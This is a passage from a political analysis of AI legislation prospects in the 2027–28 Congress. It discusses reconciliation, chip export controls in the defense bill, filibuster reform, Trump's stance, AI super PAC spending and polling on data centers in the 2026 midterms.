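The 2021 minimum wage fight shows how strictly the Byrd rule limits regulation of private companies. Democrats wanted to raise the wage to $15 an hour in a reconciliation bill, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The parliamentarian still advised against it, because the budget effect was incidental to a rule about what employers pay. A duty to test frontier models or a rule on who pays for AI harms would have an even weaker case for inclusion in a reconciliation bill.

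Trump can still veto a reconciliation bill, so reconciliation would help in 2027 and 2028 only if he favored an AI measure that fewer than four Republican senators would support, and it's hard to think of one. Reconciliation will be much more useful to Democrats if they also hold the White House.

### The defense bill and the fight over chips

The annual defense bill already carries AI measures, though they concern chips rather than models. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control bills aimed at China. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, and negotiators then had to settle on one text. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National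 Defense Authorization*.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in overseas data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
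- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines already in China, so that companies could do so with American permission.

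Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and he gave it on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signaled support. As of December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the defense bill but had not released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days.

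A year earlier, negotiators removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The difference the next year was the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that by late November many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls. In both years the measures could be attached to the defense bill, but negotiators still had to agree to keep them in it.

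Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will "have to sign" almost anything in the bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. He expects a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and Congress gains more control over chip sales.

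Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. The House overrode him 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. So West may be too sure that Trump has no choice but to sign, but the defense bill route is stronger than West's argument implies, because such a bill can attract enough votes to override a veto.

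Congress has also used war funding to get a reluctant president to sign domestic policy. In May 2007 Democrats attached a minimum wage increase to an Iraq war funding bill. Bush had vetoed an earlier version because it set a timetable for withdrawing troops, but he signed the second one with the wage increase still in it.

The Congress of 2027 and 2028 should produce two defense bills, which it usually finishes in December. That is too late for anyone who wants a frontier safety law in early 2027, but if a separate bill stalls, its supporters could try to add it to a defense bill. Their chances would depend heavily on the subject. Testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons is close to the work of the Armed Services committees, but supporters of a rule on who can sue an AI developer would need to persuade negotiators to take on a fight that has little to do with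 defense.

### Could Democrats change the filibuster?

Senate Democrats could end the 60-vote threshold for legislation with 51 votes. Formally changing the Senate's rules is difficult because ending debate on a change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. But a simple majority can set a new precedent by voting to overrule the presiding officer, which is how Democrats in 2013 and Republicans in 2017 ended the 60-vote threshold for nominations. With 56 members, the Democratic caucus could lose five votes and still succeed.

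Van Hollen campaigned for majority leader partly on changing the filibuster. On November 19 he said that he would personally like to end the 60-vote requirement, but that the decision was not his, according to News From The States' *Running for US Senate leader, Van Hollen backs ending filibuster* (2026). Eleven days later he argued for a "talking filibuster", in which senators who oppose a bill would have to hold the floor and speak against it. Inquisitr's *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16* (2026) reports that he called the change "not a day one issue" and said Democrats first had to discuss how much Republican obstruction would justify it.

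Van Hollen also wanted to limit the majority leader's power, arguing that the leader should not be able to deny bipartisan bills a vote (Stevenson, 2026, *Van Hollen makes final pitch as Democrats vote on majority leader*). That change might help AI legislation more than a talking filibuster would, because a bill with 65 supporters already has the votes to overcome a filibuster but still needs floor time.

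In October, Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, proposed changing Senate rules to make it easier to pass popular bills, according to Everett (2026), *Senate rules would change under sweeping bipartisan proposal*. Talking Points Memo reported in *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules* that Van Hollen and Tim Kaine of Virginia have endorsed the plan.

The plan faces two immediate problems. It will lose its Republican author just as it needs Republican votes, because Daines is leaving the Senate (Ambarian, 2026, *As Senate tenure ends, Daines advocates reforms to chamber's rules*). Merkley has also annoyed fellow Democrats by blocking a vote on changes to a bipartisan permitting bill that passed the Senate in November, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026).

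Van Hollen lost the leadership race, and Schumer has said that the whole caucus should decide on any change to the filibuster. Democrats last tried to change it in January 2022, when they proposed a talking filibuster for a voting rights bill. Two of their 50 members voted no, and it failed 48 to 52.

Even if Democrats ended the filibuster this time, it would do little for AI legislation while Trump is president. If he opposed a bill, they would still need 11 Republican senators to override his veto. If he supported it, they could probably find the four Republicans needed to break a filibuster. Ending the filibuster would mainly let Democrats send Trump a bill that no Republican backed and make him veto it publicly. That could help them in the 2028 election, but it wouldn't produce a law before then.

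### Would Trump sign an AI bill?

Trump has signed one law that restricts a use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. His wife campaigned for it, and only two House members voted against it. The law doesn't require developers to test or limit frontier models, so his signature shows only that he doesn't reject every AI rule.

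Trump has preferred executive action on frontier models. His June 2026 order provides for voluntary reviews that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

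So the administration is willing to restrict frontier developers when it can choose which ones and when. A statute would set standards that courts could enforce against both the government and developers. Trump may object to that more than to the restrictions themselves.

In mid-September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29, the White House and AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to running their own safeguards, undergoing external audits and having their boards oversee safety. Franzen notes that the accord did not establish a regulator in law but left room for later legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the text, according to a Semafor report that Franzen cites.

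A supporter of legislation could read the accord as a first draft of a bill. Companies that have promised external audits will find it harder to call mandatory audits unworkable. But the accord also gives Trump a reason to veto a bill, because he can say the companies have already agreed to act.

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The announcement suggested that he was taking the risks more seriously than in September. The task force also kept the work inside the executive branch.

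Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he would accept light duties and reject strict ones. On the earlier scale, he may prefer a 1 or a 2 to a 0.

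Hashim thinks the election will move Trump further. Trump hates losing, Hashim argues, and will wonder how his closest advisers steered him so wrong, and could replace some of them. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation, because they don't want to anger the new Congress and expect a Democratic president after 2028. Public concern about AI is also growing. Hashim adds that nothing is certain with Trump.

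The point about the companies is the most convincing. They have already signed the accord, and the Anthropic episode gave them a reason to want a written legal standard they can plan around. If the largest developers asked Trump to sign a bill, he would lose his main reason for vetoing it.

The point about Trump is weaker. Hashim wrote on the morning after the election, before anyone could see how Trump would react, and the speech against robust regulation came 15 days later. Trump can't run for president again, so he has less need to follow the voters. He also has close ties to people in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, and attended its dinner with Trump on October 17, Franzen reports. The donation helps explain why the industry's view will reach Trump before he decides, though it doesn't show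 what Brockman wants from an AI bill.

Trump's relations with the Democratic leadership are hard to predict, and his remarks about Schumer are of little help in predicting what would happen to a particular bill. In late November Trump said it would be "very hard" to work with Schumer. After Schumer won on December 1, Trump said Schumer "deserves it" and "did a good job", according to ABC News.

On this evidence, Trump seems more likely to sign a modest bill that major developers accept than the strong one Hashim expects. He could probably sustain a veto of a strict bill, since he needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives. The White House asked Congress for preemption in its March 2026 framework, and Trump could ask Democrats who want mandatory testing to accept it in return for his signature.

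## What did the AI super PACs spend, and what did it buy?

Members of Congress who consider trading preemption for mandatory testing also have to think about who might pay for advertisements in their next campaign. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of it favored Democrats and $29 million favored Republicans. Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the money is fairly easy to trace, but its effect is much harder to establish.

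### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced funding. One of its strategists, Josh Vlasto, also worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The network wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, including those on liability, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's campaign finance tracker.

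The lead committee mostly passes its money to others. Think Big supports and opposes Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for supporters of data centers in mid-October. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million the network reported raising. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

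The network's own announcements gave larger figures. In February 2026 it claimed more than $125 million, although its filings for 2025 came to $50.1 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By April it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the gap may be pledged money, which donors can decide not to give. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, which he called "so much of a distraction".

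Leading the Future's committees spent $37.3 million on 50 races: $18.8 million to support Republicans, $10.3 million to support Democrats and $8.2 million to oppose one Democrat, Alex Bores. The Intercept also found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

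### Public First

Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic is its main funder. Its partisan arms are Jobs and Democracy PAC, run by former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Defending Our Values, run by former Utah congressman Chris Stewart, a Republican.

The network wants stronger safeguards. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift in February 2026, it said the nonprofit at the center of the network "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", as WYSU (2026) reported. A group with that position could support preemption if the federal safeguards were strong enough.

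The nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). It doesn't have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check that figure. Anthropic has given it $40 million in total, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. If the condition held, that money came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. The condition also limits campaign spending less than it appears to, because a gift for a group's other work frees up money for campaigns.

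Some donors gave to the super PACs directly and under their own names. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who also works at the company. An employee of Google DeepMind gave $250,000.

By December 1, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.49 million on races, according to Transformer. Defending Our Values had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Together they spent $26.4 million, about $11 million less than Leading the Future.

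Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics suggest Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Neither point shows that the safety argument is insincere, since a company can believe in a rule and also expect to gain from it. But whether members of Congress hear from Public First or Leading the Future, they are hearing from a group with a commercial backer.

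### Meta, smaller groups and Elon Musk

Meta concentrated on state races. Its committees include Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker with data to June 2026. Two more, American Tech Excellence and META California, held $45 million and $20 million respectively and were dormant as of June. State races still matter for federal law because state rules are why companies bargain over preemption.

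Several smaller groups also spent on congressional races:

- Guardrails Alliance calls itself a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. It spent $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.
- Tomorrow Together, which also favors regulation, announced $4 million in spending.
- You Can Push Back focuses mainly on AI regulation. Its funder is Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency.
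- Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group. It spent about $2 million on four Republican candidates for the Senate, in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

The figures for the first two groups come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and those for the last group come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

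AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total covers both sides and includes gifts to nonprofits, so it is much larger than what super PACs spent on candidates.

Elon Musk also owns an AI company, but his midterm spending was general political spending, so his candidates' losses are poor evidence about how voters or members of Congress respond to AI money. According to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026), he spent $446 million on the midterms, more than five times as much as all the AI super PACs together, and only one of his candidates won in 21 races. Steinhorn writes as an opponent of Musk, and the count doesn't separate safe seats from close ones.

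### Did the advertisements mention AI?

The AI super PACs' advertisements often didn't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two main networks. Leading the Future funded an advertisement saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

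The AI and crypto industries used the same approach in the Illinois primaries in March. Fortune (2026) reported that their television ads and fliers mostly promised to resist Trump and only occasionally alluded to either industry. But in Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI openly and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

A committee that wants to win has good reason to use whatever message works, but this makes it hard to infer voters' views on AI policy from the results. Many voters who saw the advertisements had no way of knowing that AI was the reason for them, although the candidates and their colleagues in Congress knew.

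### The main contests

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million there against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law. Public First spent about $13 million supporting him by Sledge's count, or about $15 million according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

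Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Lasher also supports a data center moratorium, which Bores does not. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article that Encode reposted. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped raise AI as an issue.

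After New York, the industry's network became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

South Carolina was the large exception. Leading the Future's committees backed Darline Graham through her Republican runoff and then against Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline". Published totals for this spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because later counts include later filings. Hashim calls this the only competitive general election the network entered. That may be slightly too strong, because American Mission also spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana's 1st district, where the race was still too close to call the morning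 after the election.

| Contest | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); $13–15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| Illinois 2nd, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. (Leading the Future) | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic primary | $1.1 million for Melissa Bean (Leading the Future) | Bean won |
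| South Carolina Senate | Up to $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Graham won the runoff but lost to Annie Andrews |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her in the general election (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout won the primary but lost to Don Davis |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the primary (You Can Push Back) | Rutinel beat Evans |
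| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques became the nominee but lost to Shomari Figures |

Some of Public First's candidates also lost. In Alabama, the group backed a Republican in a district that the state had redrawn to favor his party, but the Democrat won.

### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates, 18 in seats their party always wins and two in close races. The 18 win and the two lose. The committee can report that 90% of its candidates won, even though every result would have been the same if it had spent nothing.

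The committee may even have done worse than chance. If each safe candidate had a 99% chance of winning and each of the others had a 50% chance, we would expect 18.8 wins without the committee's help, compared with the actual 18.

Fairshake's 2026 record looks similar. The committee said its side had won 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

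The amount spent is a better guide than the number of races, because committees spend most where they think they can make a difference. Across crypto and AI super PACs, competitive contests made up 26% of the races but drew 72% of the money, while safe contests made up 61% of the races and drew 18%.

Even so, election results alone don't show whether the money made a difference. Graham might have lost by more without it. Tomorrow Together had a perfect record, but in such a lopsided year almost any group that favored Democrats in close races would have looked effective. To measure the effect of campaign spending, researchers need to compare similar voters who did and didn't receive the message.

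### What experiments show about persuasion and access

The best evidence on persuasion suggests that general election campaigns change very few minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left a randomly chosen comparison group alone. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero, both in those experiments and in nine new ones that Kalla and Broockman ran.

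They found two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who might care. Contact long before an election could also shift opinions, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just vote for their party.

Most of these experiments tested canvassing, telephone calls and mail, but super PACs rely heavily on television and online video. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, covered elections from 2000 to 2018 and compared places that saw different amounts of advertising, including neighboring counties in different television markets. Advertising won votes, and had a much larger effect in congressional and state races than in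 presidential ones.

These findings suggest that an AI super PAC can get the most from its money in primaries, especially for House seats, where many voters know little about the candidates, as in the New York primary. That makes the networks' heavy spending on primaries look sensible. A few million dollars probably changes much less in a Senate general election, where other groups spend heavily and most voters are loyal to a party.

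Money can also affect politicians without changing an election. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group randomly chose whether to tell each office that these members were donors or only that they were constituents.

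Donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time when the office thought they were ordinary constituents, and 12.5% of the time when it knew they were donors. Including meetings with other senior aides, the rates were 5.5% and 18.8%.

The experiment measured meetings, not votes, and its donors had given directly to campaigns, which a super PAC can't do. Still, it suggests a plausible reason to spend money on candidates who will win anyway. Think Big spent $985,529 on Joseph Morelle and $599,280 on Jimmy Panetta, both sitting Democrats, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Members who have received that much help will probably agree to talk with the network when an AI bill reaches a committee.

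### Does the money work by deterrence?

A super PAC can also deter members of Congress from opposing it if they believe its money could unseat them. Suppose it spends $40 million against one senator, who loses. If ten other senators then drop their objections to a bill to avoid the same treatment, the super PAC has gained ten votes by paying for one campaign.

Fairshake is the usual example. In 2024, it and other crypto committees spent $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat skeptical of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat. That claim is doubtful because Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate, losing by less than four points while Trump won the state by 11.

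In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which the crypto industry had wanted. It set federal rules for *stablecoins*, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth one dollar. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. Two of them, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, had each received about $10 million in help from the industry in 2024.

The sequence fits the deterrence argument, but other explanations fit it too. Fairshake chose to support candidates who already seemed friendly. Trump and most Republicans wanted the bill, and some Democrats thought that weak rules for stablecoins were better than none. Democrats also blocked the bill in May 2025 and won changes before they let it proceed. Legislators who were afraid of Fairshake would have been less likely to do that. Fear of Fairshake may have changed some votes, but nobody has shown how many.

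The crypto industry then failed to repeat its success. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that Democratic opposition stopped the Clarity Act, a larger crypto bill, from advancing in the Senate in September 2026. The industry still had a great deal of money to spend on the election then. In November, Brown won the Ohio special election even though crypto committees had spent $64 million against him.

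AI companies are in a weaker position than crypto companies were in 2024. Few voters had strong views on stablecoins, so a senator could please the industry with almost no risk of losing votes. But many voters distrust AI and dislike data centers, and a candidate can attack an opponent for having the industry's support, as Andrews did. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated this hostility.

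Crypto's critics also had no comparable funding. On AI, a member of Congress who votes against Leading the Future's wishes may get help from Public First or Guardrails Alliance, and one who accepts Leading the Future's support may face ads attacking them for it. Guardrails Alliance ran such ads against Buckhout in North Carolina.

Leading the Future also did little to threaten members of Congress. All of its opposition spending went against Bores, a state legislator, and the network punished no sitting member for an AI vote. As Hashim and Irwin point out, it spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Public First did spend against an incumbent, Evans in Colorado, and he lost, though in a very bad year for Republicans.

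### What the donors plan, and what members fear

Some of the industry's donors have lost enthusiasm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Ron Conway, an investor and longtime Democratic donor, regretted giving to Leading the Future, according to a colleague whom Hashim and Irwin cite. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

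It still has just over $20 million. Public First's three super PACs had less than $2 million between them at the end of September, although its nonprofit can give them more at any time. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto committees spent about $170 million of roughly $260 million, so they may have around $90 million left for later fights.

Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Carson describes politics as "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate". That approach doesn't require AI to become most people's main concern, and it would suit primaries, where a few thousand committed voters can decide the result.

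White argues that crypto super PACs get much of their power from lawmakers' fear, and that lawmakers now have much less to fear. Hashim says the same of the AI industry's committees. Both infer this from the results rather than from anything lawmakers have told them, but the inference is reasonable for general elections. The industry spent heavily in South Carolina and lost, and Brown's return shows that even a much larger sum may not be enough.

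Primaries are different because most House members hold safe seats, so a challenger from their own party is often the greater danger. Bores did lose his primary, regardless of what Lasher does in Congress. Crypto committees spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, and $30.8 million of it supported the winning side. A House Democrat considering sponsoring a strict AI bill can still reasonably worry about a 2028 primary.

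Hashim expects Leading the Future to regroup and adopt a much more partisan plan for that election. If that means backing Republicans, the group will have a harder time winning the Democratic votes needed for preemption in 2027 and 2028.

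## Did voters care about AI in 2026?

Very few voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI in 2026, but more than half told exit pollsters that AI data centers mattered a great deal to their vote. The results differ mostly because pollsters asked different questions. Members of Congress have to decide which finding to act on.

| Poll | What pollsters asked | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
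| New York Times/Siena, published October 23 | The most important issue in deciding their vote | In their own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| New York Times/Siena in battleground states, published October 4 | The same | In their own words | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, released October 26 | The most important problem facing the US | Picked one | 3% picked AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | Gave one | 3% said AI data centers |
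| NBC News exit poll, November 3 | How much the issue mattered in their vote for Congress | Rated it | 56% said it was a crucial or major factor |

Hashim and colleagues collected the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos results. The October NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the exit poll figure from Hickok and Rotenberg.

### Three ways to ask what matters

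When the national New York Times/Siena poll asked voters an open question, the economy came first with 22%, and AI or data centers tied for 19th place. Open questions can understate concern about an issue because interviewers suggest no answers and each person can give only one. For example, a voter who thinks a data center has raised her electricity bill will probably say "the cost of living".

Giving survey respondents a list of answers can change the result dramatically. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). When they asked an open question about the country's most important problem, only 2.4% of people named energy shortages, public schools, abortion or pollution. When they listed those four subjects for another group and said people could name something else instead, 60% chose one of the four. Despite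 this effect, AI got only 3% when Reuters/Ipsos had people pick from a list.

A rating scale lets voters say that more than one issue matters to them. A voter who scores prices 10 out of 10 for importance, corruption 9 and data centers 8 would name prices if she had to pick one issue, but she could still call data centers a major factor. If every voter thought as she does, data centers would get 0% when a poll asks for the top issue and 100% when it asks whether they are a major factor.

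Ratings tend to overstate how much voters care about an issue, since voters give up nothing by calling it major. They are more useful for comparing issues. More voters gave high ratings to corruption and the cost of living, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were not the most crucial issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the economy worried voters most.

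The sources also disagree about what voters were rating. Hickok and Rotenberg describe the subject as "AI and data centers", but CBS News and Reason both describe it as AI *data centers*. CBS's description is probably more reliable, because it was reporting its own exit polls. If it is right, the 56% were rating the buildings that run AI, and the figure is very weak evidence of whether they had thought about dangerous models.

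### Did data centers change anyone's vote?

In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community. CBS found that most opponents voted for Democrats and concluded that the opposition had helped Democratic candidates.

Most opponents of a local data center could have voted Democratic even if the issue had no effect on their vote. Suppose that 76 of every 100 voters oppose a local data center, 54 vote Democratic, and the two are unrelated. About 41 of the 76 opponents would still vote Democratic, which is a majority. The CBS results also give reason to doubt that the issue changed votes, because most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

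Some evidence points to a Democratic advantage. Hart Research surveyed voters in battleground districts after the election and found that they preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, whereas neither party had led in August. These voters also thought, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and his party put data centers ahead of ordinary Americans, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The results were published by Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants data centers to run on clean energy. Voters who already preferred Democrats may also have favored them on every issue, including this one.

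Opinion on data centers had changed quickly. In December 2025, most Americans were barely paying attention to them, according to *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025). Opposition in Annenberg's polling then rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, PBS News reported in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

Other polls from the same months disagree on how many Americans opposed data centers near them. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. In June the firm Milltown found 34% opposed to one near their home and 38% in favor, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The large gap suggests that many people had no settled view and reacted to the wording. In the Milltown poll, 49% supported a data center moratorium and 16% opposed one, so some people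 who did not oppose a data center near their home still supported a pause.

### What the campaigns advertised

Campaigns spent as if voters cared about AI. By early September, they and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate, according to an NPR analysis carried by MPR News (2026). Climate Power, using data from the tracking firm AdImpact, put the final total at $311 million in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats spent $234 million of that and Republicans $71 million.

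This was still a small part of the campaign. Spending on advertisements that mentioned data centers equaled about 3% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact had projected in 2025 for political advertising over the whole cycle, and many of those advertisements also covered other subjects. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, according to a Washington Post analysis that Hashim and colleagues cite.

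The House Democrats' campaign committee encouraged this. A party committee can't privately coordinate its advertising with super PACs, so it posts suggested messages on public web pages, which is called *redboxing*. The committee mentioned AI or data centers in its posts for almost half of the key battleground races. It often attacked Republicans for backing a bill that gave data center developers $80 billion in tax breaks.

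Republicans used the theme too. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. NPR found that both parties were making largely the same case against data centers, saying they get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need limits. A rare exception was a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

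It is unclear whether the advertisements worked. Campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were doing badly with voters. Reason notes that Democrats who ran advertisements about data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to attack them for. Another possibility is that Democrats used the message most in districts that were hard for them to win.

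Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that support for AI hurt Republicans. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were boosters. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Republicans in Congress tend to support data centers, so boosters would probably be common in any group of losing Republicans.

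### The local votes on data centers

Voters had a more direct say in towns and counties that held ballot measures on data centers. They voted for limits in 46 of the 49 measures decided by December 5.

| When | Measures decided | Voters favored limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 3 | 6 | 6 |
| November 3 | 41 | 40 |
| December 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 46 |

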